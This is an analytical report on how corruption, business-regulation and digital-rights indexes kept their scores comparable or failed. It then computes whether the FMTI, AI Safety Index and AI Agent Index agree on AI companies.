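Older indexes have faced changing questions, uncertain funding and pressure from those they rate. Transparency International has scored countries on corruption since 1995. The World Bank ranked countries on business regulation for nearly two decades, then closed the ranking after staff reported altered data. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) scores technology companies on what they disclose about privacy and free expression, which makes it the index most similar to the FMTI. Stanford's AI Index, despite its name, is a yearly report that collects statistics from many sources, including the FMTI.

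### A new baseline for the Corruption Perceptions Index

Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index measures how corrupt experts and businesspeople believe each country's public sector to be. It combines data from institutions such as the World Bank, the World Justice Project and the Economist Intelligence Unit, according to an audit by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Transparency International does not run its own survey, and those institutions bear most of the cost of gathering evidence, so the index is cheaper to repeat every year than one whose publisher has to read thousands of company documents.

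Readers could not safely compare Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) scores from different years before 2012. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Post-2012 CPI Scores Can't Be Compared Across Time, Either* (2014) lists several reasons a country's score could move even if its own reputation had not: Transparency International might have changed its formula or the list of countries, or opinions of other countries might have shifted. The organization said clearly that the old scores were not comparable, but according to the blog, many people had repeated the point without much apparent success.

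Transparency International changed both the method and the scale of its Corruption Perceptions Index in 2012. Its *Governments should hear the global outcry against corruption* (2012) announced that scores, which had run from 0 to 10, would now run from 0 to 100. A reader who sees 4.2 one year and 43 the next is unlikely to miss the break in the series. The FMTI kept its 100-point scale when its questions were rewritten in 2025, and journalists reported the scores of 58 and 40 side by side.

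The new method also fixed 2012 as a permanent baseline. Transparency International converts each supplier's ratings to a common scale with this formula:

converted score = 45 + 20 × (country's rating − supplier's 2012 average) / supplier's 2012 standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the supplier's ratings were spread. Suppose a supplier's ratings averaged 50 in 2012, with a standard deviation of 10. A country rated 60 gets a converted score of 65. If the supplier later raises every country by five points, that country's score rises to 75. If Transparency International had recalculated the average each year, the country would have stayed at 65, and the scores would not have shown the worldwide improvement.

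Land Portal's *Corruption Perception Index (CPI)* repeats Transparency International's position that scores are comparable from 2012 onward, partly because the index now takes only one year's data from each supplier. A post on the Global Anticorruption Blog disputes this. A country's score can change just because a supplier stops covering it. The final score is the average of the country's converted scores, so a country with 40, 50, 60 and 70 gets 55. If the supplier that gave it 70 drops out, its score falls to 50 even if no supplier has changed its assessment. Transparency International publishes a margin of error for each score, which helps readers ignore small movements. The FMTI's critics asked for margins of error in 2023 but never got them.

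The organization also invited the Joint Research Centre to assess the new method and the effects of the change. The invitation made the Centre less independent as an auditor, but its assessment gave outsiders an account of the break from someone other than the publisher.

A poor score can damage a country's reputation with investors, so governments have some reason to want a better one. To raise its score by pressure alone, a government would have to influence several separate institutions at once. One of them, the World Bank, proved open to such pressure in an index of its own.

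### How pressure ended Doing Business

From 2003 to 2019, the World Bank's Doing Business reports ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. Politicians promised voters a better place in the ranking. The Bank's own staff produced it, relying on local lawyers and accountants to report on each country's rules.

Method changes had caused trouble in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking before anyone reported altered data. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, apologized to Chile because its fall in the ranking came largely from new measures rather than worse business conditions. Readers could not have told which was the cause from the published ranks alone. Romer later clarified that he had seen no sign of manipulation.

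In June 2020, staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The World Bank paused the next edition and began a series of audits. That December, it published corrections that moved China from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition and Azerbaijan from 34th to 28th in the 2020 edition. The altered data had therefore improved China's position and worsened Azerbaijan's.

Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021), a post on an economics blog, says that Bank insiders, under pressure from national governments, pressed the researchers to change their findings, and the researchers did. An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale gives a fuller account. Al Bawaba's *World Bank to Stop Issuing Doing Business Reports* (2021) describes allegations that Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, and Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive, had applied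 pressure over China's data. Georgieva rejected the findings about her, and the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, kept her in her post. Norvan Reports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report* includes a passage from the investigation about Azerbaijan, which describes how Simeon Djankov, one of the index's founders, overruled the team and demanded that it leave out three reforms.

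The Bank closed the index on September 16, 2021, the day it released the investigation. "Trust in the research of the World Bank Group is vital," the World Bank (2021) said. It had also commissioned an outside review of the method, which appeared four days after the closure with the World Bank's *Report on External Panel Review of Doing Business Methodology* (2021). The Independent Evaluation Group, the Bank's internal evaluator, says in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* that it had sent management a draft report eight days before the closure. After the closure, it had to turn its recommendations for Doing Business into general lessons for other indicators.

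The outside panel had also heard of several cases in which governments pressured local contributors over their answers. It objected that the Bank sold governments advice on improving the scores that the Bank itself gave them.

The Bank had plenty of money and staff, so a shortage of either doesn't explain the closure. Governments own the Bank, fund it and borrow from it, which gave those being rated more influence over it than any AI company has over Stanford or the Future of Life Institute. Managers could also change results before publication without readers being able to tell. The problems in the 2018 edition took more than two and a half years to come to light, and did so only because staff reported them.

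Business Ready, the World Bank's successor to Doing Business, first came out in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. The Bank published its rules for collecting data and approving results, and it releases the detailed answers so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. It gives no single overall rank for governments to dispute. These safeguards make a late change to the calculation much easier to catch, but they do less to stop a government from telling local lawyers how to answer the questionnaire. Business Ready also cannot extend the old series, even for countries whose governments never pressed anyone, because its method and list of countries are new.

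### How Ranking Digital Rights kept its scores comparable

RDR has published seven editions since 2015.

| Edition | Companies | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16 | First index |
| 2017 | 22 | Mobile systems such as Android added |
| 2018 | 22 | – |
| 2019 | 24 | – |
| 2020 | 26 | Indicators rise from 35 to 58; Amazon and Alibaba added |
| 2022 | 14 platforms | Telecom companies move to a separate scorecard |
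| 2025 | 14 platforms | Same indicators as 2022; ByteDance replaces Yahoo |

The 2020 revision of the Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) index resembles the FMTI's revision five years later. RDR wanted to cover targeted advertising and algorithms, about which companies disclosed very little, and spent more than a year on the change. According to its *2020 RDR Index methodology*, more than 90 experts commented before the team published draft indicators in October 2019. The team then tested the drafts on companies, published the results and held another public consultation.

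The new questions lowered most companies' total scores, and RDR said so on the page that presented the method. Companies that had previously scored highest, including Google, Microsoft and Vodafone, fell the most, while Twitter and Apple lost less than other American platforms. Adding the same number of points back to every company's score would therefore have been misleading.

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) removed every new or revised question from its 2020 results and compared the rest with the same questions from 2019. RDR's *How did companies scores change from 2019 to 2020?* reports that 22 of the 24 companies improved on these comparable questions and only Google and AT&T declined, although the total scores alone suggested that the industry had got worse.

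The comparison worked because RDR divides each indicator into several elements and records full, partial or no credit for each one. When the team revised part of an indicator, it could still compare the elements it had left alone. An FMTI indicator is a single point, so if it is reworded, no part of it can be compared with earlier years. The 2025 revision left only nine indicators unchanged.

However, the filtered result covers only questions that companies had already had years to study, and it leaves out the advertising and algorithm questions that RDR had come to consider urgent. Both results from 2020 are accurate, because the companies had become more open about the old subjects but disclosed very little about the new ones.

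In 2025 Ranking Digital Rights kept its 2022 indicators but refined some of its criteria. *Score changes since 2022* (2025) explains that the team therefore rescored a small number of the 2022 answers under the refined criteria. This mattered because many of the real changes were small. Amazon, Yandex, Kakao, Meta and Apple each moved by less than 1.2 points in three years, so slightly stricter scoring could have turned a gain into a loss.

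X, formerly Twitter, fell by 14.62 points, far too large a drop to be a result of scoring. It had stopped disclosing how it oversees human rights and, by the cutoff, had published no transparency report for 2022 or 2023. It released a report a month later, in September 2024, but received no credit for it. A later cutoff would have made the fall somewhat smaller, but X had also taken down many of its older reports.

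Companies have tried to influence their results mostly by arguing. RDR shows each company its preliminary scores and often discusses them by phone, but it changes a score only if the company can point to a public document. This rule excludes unpublished facts of the kind companies supplied for the FMTI, so RDR's scores better reflect what anyone can look up. However, the public never learns what a company would have disclosed if asked.

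### Three homes and a shrinking staff

The data from Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) has been more stable than its finances. Rebecca MacKinnon, a writer on internet freedom, founded the project in 2013, and it was part of New America, a Washington think tank, for its first decade. By 2020 it had more than a dozen staff, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ranking Digital Rights pays tribute to departing founder Rebecca MacKinnon*. It also used 32 outside researchers in 17 countries for the 2020 index.

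Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) listed eight current funders on its funding page in June 2020, including the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the US State Department. It took no money from companies it ranked or might rank later. The Ford Foundation granted New America $765,000 for the two years from May 2019, partly as core support for RDR. A second Ford grant gave RDR $600,000 for the next two years, a third of which Ford added midway through.

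In January 2024 Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that rates 2,000 large companies on their social and environmental record. RDR's *Executive Summary* (2025) explains that it dropped Yahoo, which had done comparatively well, because the alliance's selection criteria did not suit a company owned by private equity. The comparison with 2022 was unaffected by this change because it used only the 13 companies included both times.

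The alliance then ran short of money itself. It had hired heavily in late 2024, just before the United States dismantled its aid agency and American philanthropy came under strain. In World Benchmarking Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the director calls 2025 the most challenging year in the alliance's history. Forty-nine people left, 85 positions remained, and management dissolved its single-field teams, including the digital technology team that RDR had belonged to. Ranking Digital Rights' *Acknowledgments* (2025) lists a team of five and three funders: the Ford Foundation, Democracy Fund and Omidyar Network.

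Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) became independent in April 2026, according to Altiorem's *Ranking Digital Rights*. Superbloom, a design non-profit, now handles its money as fiscal sponsor. RDR's *Who We Are* names three directors, an outside research adviser and a fellow. The project then received an award from a data-breach lawsuit, news that RDR said "initially defied belief". Such unexpected money can pay for an edition, but it is too unpredictable to plan a series around.

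The series may also change direction. In Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, the directors announce quick investigations of companies they have not covered before and a program on the makers of generative AI. They also describe pressure on groups like theirs to take corporate money and to automate intellectual work. Quick investigations cost less than scoring 14 companies on 43 services and could be more useful to campaigners, but they would not add a data point to the series.

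### Stanford's AI Index as a republisher

The AI Index began in 2017 under the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a Stanford research program, and the university's institute for human-centered AI now produces it. The institute calls the report annual, but no edition is dated 2020 because publication moved from winter to spring. Lynch notes that academics and people from industry steer the index. The steering committee listed in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the companies whose products the report covers. A small staff led by an editor-in-chief, Sha Sajadieh, and a research manager does the daily work, with help from student researchers.

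Companies in the field also help fund the AI Index. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, a secondhand source, lists Google, OpenAI, Infosys, the data company Quid, the National Science Foundation and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy as supporters of the 2026 edition, but gives no amounts. RDR's own rules would require it to refuse support from two of them. There is no evidence that any supporter has altered a figure, and the report gives no company an overall grade, so a supporter has less to gain from influencing it than a government had from a better rank in Doing Business.

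The AI Index has lasted partly because it is a collection of charts rather than a single series. Many of the charts come from other organizations, such as GitHub, LinkedIn, McKinsey and the research group Epoch AI. If one supplier stops or changes its method, the editors can drop or replace a chart and publish the rest. Each chart's consistency from year to year depends on its supplier, so the report's survival is little evidence that any particular chart is comparable over time.

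The FMTI supplies data to the AI Index, so coverage of the AI Index that repeats the fall in the FMTI's 2025 scores does not independently confirm it. Both indexes report the same number and come from the same university.

### What the lasting series had in common

Two series remained usable after a major revision, Transparency International's because it set aside its first 17 years and started again from a fixed baseline, and RDR's because it kept enough old questions to calculate a result across the revision. Starting again is simpler and suits an index with a long future, since the lost years matter less with every edition. The FMTI has only three editions, so starting again would lose a large share of its data.

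In both cases the publisher also told readers where the break was. Telling readers does not by itself stop people from misusing a series, as happened with the early corruption scores. RDR's approach worked better because it gave journalists a comparable number to print instead of the misleading one.

Doing Business ended because people with power over its researchers could change the results, though it also had consistency problems. Outside funding and published answers make such interference harder. Readers would have more trouble detecting a late change in the AI Safety Index, which keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, than in the FMTI, which publishes the answers with the scores.

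The Aid Transparency Index, which has rated major aid agencies since 2012, will have no 2026 edition. Its publisher reports in Devex's *The 2026 Aid Transparency Index is canceled. Here’s what it means* that it could not find the money. The 50 agencies the index covered spent $237 billion in 2023. The publisher is not a neutral judge of the index's effectiveness, but a dozen years of data and the size of the subject were evidently not enough to secure the next grant.

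Being based in academia could also be a weakness for the FMTI and the AI Agent Index. In *The politics of internet freedom rankings*, Lokot and Wijermars (2023) compared seven rankings published between 2002 and 2020 and concluded that those from academic collaborations tend to end sooner, most likely because universities fund projects rather than institutions. Lokot had done research for two of the rankings, including RDR's. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because only one of the seven, the OpenNet Initiative, was an academic collaboration. It ran from 2007 to 2013, longer than the Web Index, which came from a non-profit foundation and lasted three years.

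Their finding about archives is based on more cases. The 2008 edition of one ranking survived only as a snapshot in the Internet Archive, and much of the Web Index's data had become hard to reach. Freedom on the Net, a ranking of countries by the non-profit Freedom House, offered raw data for only its two latest editions at the time of the study. RDR had posted the data for every year, which made its later comparisons possible for outsiders as well. A team can post its data while it still has staff, and the data will remain useful if the money runs out.

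These cases don't establish a general rule. The indexes are well known because they lasted or failed in public, so the comparison leaves out any that disappeared quietly after one edition. The causes are also hard to separate. RDR has careful methods, no corporate funding and support from sympathetic foundations, and nobody can say which of these kept it going.

The older indexes also had an easier subject to track, because it changed less between editions. Countries have tax offices and courts every year, and RDR could follow services such as Facebook and Gmail for a decade, although it lost one when Microsoft closed Skype in 2025. The FMTI scored OpenAI on GPT-4 in one edition and on o3 in the next. The questions an AI index can keep fixed are probably those about the company, such as how it treats whistleblowers or reports incidents, because they still apply after a model is replaced.

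## Do the indexes agree about the same companies?

If an index's editions cannot be linked, a second index showing the same change would support its result. The FMTI and the AI Safety Index rank the companies they share in a broadly similar order, but they disagree about how those companies changed between 2024 and 2025. Only four companies have scores in both indexes for both years, and all four fell in the FMTI and rose in the AI Safety Index. The rank correlations and averages in this section are original calculations from the published scores.

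### Two rankings of eight companies

Eight companies appear in both the December 2025 FMTI and the July 2026 AI Safety Index, counting Google DeepMind as Google and Alibaba Cloud as Alibaba.

| Company | FMTI score (rank) | Safety score (rank) | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 (1) | 2.66 (1) | 0 |
| Google | 41 (2) | 2.01 (3) | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 (3) | 2.28 (2) | 1 |
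| DeepSeek | 32 (4) | 0.47 (7) | 9 |
| Meta | 31 (5) | 1.32 (4) | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 (6) | 0.87 (5) | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 (7) | 0.33 (8) | 1 |
| xAI | 14 (8) | 0.65 (6) | 4 |

A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For n companies without ties, the formula is:

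rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

1 − 6 × 18 / (8 × 63) = 0.79

DeepSeek accounts for half of the 18, and without it the correlation among the other seven companies is 0.93. Wan and colleagues' breakdown by topic shows why DeepSeek did comparatively well in the FMTI. The company disclosed its hardware, its computing provider, how long the final training run took and how it divided computing among its teams. It earned seven of the 13 points for computing and basic information about the model, while Anthropic and Google earned one each and OpenAI none. The AI Safety Index has no indicators on those subjects, and its panel gave DeepSeek an F in four of the six domains.

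The indexes agree mostly on the top three companies. Both put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ahead of the other five, but among those five the correlation is only 0.20. Small differences in score also affect the correlation for all eight companies. DeepSeek scored one point higher than Meta in the FMTI, and if Meta had earned two more points, the overall correlation would have been 0.86.

The indexes agree no better when the FMTI is limited to subjects closer to safety. Its 22 indicators on risks, safeguards and monitoring after release have a correlation of 0.71 with the overall safety scores, no higher than for the full FMTI. DeepSeek earned only two of these 22 points, which is much closer to the panel's view of the company. But Mistral earned eight and moves up to fourth place, although the panel ranked it last.

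Google's standing on risk differs between the two indexes. It earned one of the FMTI's five points for risks, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned three each, but the safety panel gave all three companies a C+ for risk assessment. A company earns the FMTI's point for risk evaluations only if it publishes the results when it releases the model, and Wan and colleagues found that only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had done so. The panel judges how thorough the testing is, so late publication may lower a company's grade less.

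### How little eight companies can establish

The FMTI team compiled its reports in May and June 2025, about a year before the evidence cutoff for the July 2026 AI Safety Index grades. Earlier editions of the AI Safety Index are closer in date to those reports but share fewer companies with the FMTI.

| FMTI edition | AI Safety Index edition | Companies in both | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
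| May 2024 | December 2024 | 4 | −0.40 |
| December 2025 | July 2025 | 6 | 0.71 |
| December 2025 | December 2025 | 7 | 0.71 |
| December 2025 | July 2026 | 8 | 0.79 |

In the December 2025 comparison, the indexes disagree most about xAI, which ranked last of the seven companies in the FMTI and fourth on safety. Using only the letter grades gives 0.82 instead of 0.71, because several companies tie and xAI's narrow lead over Meta and DeepSeek disappears.

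The negative correlation for 2024 comes mainly from Meta, which was the most transparent of the four companies in the FMTI but had the lowest safety score. The correlation for the same four companies was 0.80 in December 2025, after Meta had fallen to last place in the FMTI as well. The first AI Safety Index used companies' FMTI results as one of its indicators, which should have brought the rankings closer together.

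If the two rankings were unrelated, there would be a 1% to 2% chance of agreement at least as close as in the July 2026 comparison of eight companies, and about a 4% chance for the December comparison of seven. The two indexes therefore probably have something in common, but the data can't show how much. The rough 95% range for the correlation is about 0.2 to 0.96 with eight companies, and just below zero to 0.95 with seven.

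These ranges assume the shared companies are a random sample, but they are not. The Future of Life Institute selects companies mainly for how capable their models are, and so has never graded IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers in the 2025 FMTI. Adding IBM as a ninth company would give a correlation of 0.85 if the panel ranked IBM first and 0.25 if it ranked IBM last.

Z.ai is missing for a different reason. The company, then called Zhipu AI, did not reply when Wan and colleagues wrote to it, although it has answered all four of the Future of Life Institute's surveys. A company's cooperation with one index therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will appear in another.

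### Opposite directions of change

Two indexes can rank companies similarly in one year and still show different trends. Anthropic, for example, could come first in both every year while its disclosure improved and its safety practices got worse. Checking whether scores changed in the same direction over the same period is a better test, but readers can do this for only four companies.

| Company | FMTI, May 2024 to Dec. 2025 | Safety, Dec. 2024 to Dec. 2025 | Safety, Dec. 2025 to July 2026 |
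|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | +0.54 | −0.01 |
| Google | −6 | +0.53 | −0.07 |
| OpenAI | −14 | +0.99 | −0.03 |
| Meta | −29 | +0.45 | +0.22 |

The first two columns of changes cover roughly the same period and differ in direction for every company. This is weak evidence that the indexes disagree about the companies, because both indexes changed their questions during that time. If the FMTI became harder and the AI Safety Index easier, companies that changed nothing would show the same pattern.

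Comparing the companies with each other avoids part of this problem, since a change in difficulty that affected all four equally would not change their order. Meta had the largest fall in the FMTI and the smallest gain on safety, so it seems to have done worst relative to the other three on both indexes. The indexes disagree about OpenAI, which had the largest gain on safety but the second-largest fall in the FMTI. Four companies are far too few to establish whether the indexes generally agree.

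Meta's more recent results moved in opposite directions, but over different periods. Its FMTI score fell from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025, and its safety grade rose from D to D+ between December 2025 and July 2026. The 2024 FMTI score was based on what Meta disclosed about Llama 2, and the 2025 score on what it disclosed about Llama 4, its flagship in May 2025. The rise in its safety grade reflects evidence that came out between November 2025 and June 2026.

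The indexes also measure different things, and a company can become more careful about its models' risks while disclosing less about how it builds them. Meta lost FMTI points partly because, as Stanford HAI noted, it published no technical report for Llama 4. None of the 37 safety indicators requires one. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with a safety framework that gives more detail on how it identifies risks, and with paying outsiders to report flaws that could contribute to catastrophic harm.

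The third difference is the evidence each index used. For the FMTI, Meta wrote its own report in both years, and the scorers applied fixed criteria to it. The safety panel also considered news reports, lawsuits, test results and the survey, which Meta answered for the first time in 2026. Some of Meta's improvement on safety could therefore come from the panel having better information about practices Meta already had.

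The two indexes contradict each other only if they rate the same model differently on the same question at about the same time. Roughly a dozen of the 37 safety indicators appear, from their titles, to have a close counterpart in the FMTI, including those on system prompts, bug bounties, whistleblowing policies and outside testing. Comparing the two teams' evidence on these subjects for each company would be more informative than comparing total scores.

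### Where the agent cards fit

A third index, the AI Agent Index, covers some of the same companies. Staufer and colleagues found information for all eight safety fields on the card for Anthropic's Claude Code, but for only one field on each of the cards for Moonshot AI and Manus. They found the most extensive safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also the leading companies among the eight that both the FMTI and the AI Safety Index cover.

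The lowest rankings can't be compared, because neither of the other indexes has scored Moonshot AI or Manus. Counting completed fields is closer to measuring disclosure, as the FMTI does, than to judging safety.

A company's result can depend heavily on which product an index assesses. IBM received the FMTI's record score of 95 for its disclosures about the Granite 3.3 model. In the AI Agent Index, its watsonx product is one of four agents that act autonomously without a documented way for users to stop them. Both findings can be correct, since a company may document a model thoroughly for business customers but say less about the agents those customers can build with it.

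Two indexes appear to disagree about whether Z.ai has published a safety framework. Staufer and colleagues identify it as the only Chinese developer in their agent catalogue that publishes an AI safety or trust framework, but the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Z.ai had no published safety framework. This is probably because the catalogue accepts a broad range of policies, while the institute looks for a plan to identify and control severe risks. Combining the two datasets under the label "safety framework" would make it look as if Z.ai had withdrawn a document between the two editions.

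### Why agreement can be weaker evidence than it looks

Agreement between two indexes makes a trend more credible if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each index identifies the direction of change correctly 70% of the time, and a rise and a fall are equally likely to begin with. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is:

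0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84%

Now suppose that in half of all cases the two teams rely on the same document and are therefore right or wrong together. The chance that they are right when they agree falls to 75%:

(0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.49) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.58) = 75%

If they always relied on the same document, the second index would add nothing to the original 70%.

All three AI indexes depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves. A single system card, the report a developer issues on a model's abilities and risks, can earn FMTI points, improve a safety grade and fill several fields on an agent card. If the company describes its testing inaccurately, all three teams may repeat the error. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure, so a company that publishes little can score badly on both the institute's safety index and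 the FMTI for the same reason.

Willingness to cooperate may also raise a company's results in both indexes. Of the eight shared companies, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI answered the 2026 safety survey, and they took the top four places on safety. Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own FMTI reports in 2025, and Anthropic corresponded with the researchers at length. None of the other four wrote a report for that edition. Large policy teams could explain part of this pattern, since they can answer questionnaires as well as write the policies that earn credit in both indexes.

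Other connections between the indexes matter less than they appear to. Two of the AI Safety Index's nine current-harms indicators are test results from the Stanford center behind the FMTI, but the FMTI gives no points for doing well on tests. Stephen Casper worked on both the AI Agent Index and the review of the FMTI's indicators, which could make the questions more alike but not the answers. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report lists the first two FMTI editions as related work but omits the third, which suggests that the staff did not use the latest scores.

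Citing both SaferAI's and the institute's ratings of companies' safety frameworks is a clearer case of double counting. The institute's panel graded the frameworks with the help of SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so the two ratings are based on largely the same material.

Shared company documents probably do not explain all of the agreement between the indexes, judging by a rough check of the grades for individual domains. Shared documents should produce less agreement on current harms, the domain that relies most on outside tests, news reports and lawsuits, but its July 2026 grades have the highest correlation with the FMTI, at 0.91. The lowest is 0.71, for safety frameworks, where the evidence is mainly company documents. With only eight companies, however, a gap of that size between domains could easily be chance.

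Tests of how models behave are a more independent source, because a company cannot improve its results just by publishing a policy. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models act as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. In the 2025 FMTI, however, the five developers with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points, while the other eight averaged 35. The two results are compatible, since a developer can document a model well and still release it with weak safeguards. If a company's safety grade and its models' behavior in such tests both got worse over the same six months, a shared document would be unlikely to explain both declines.
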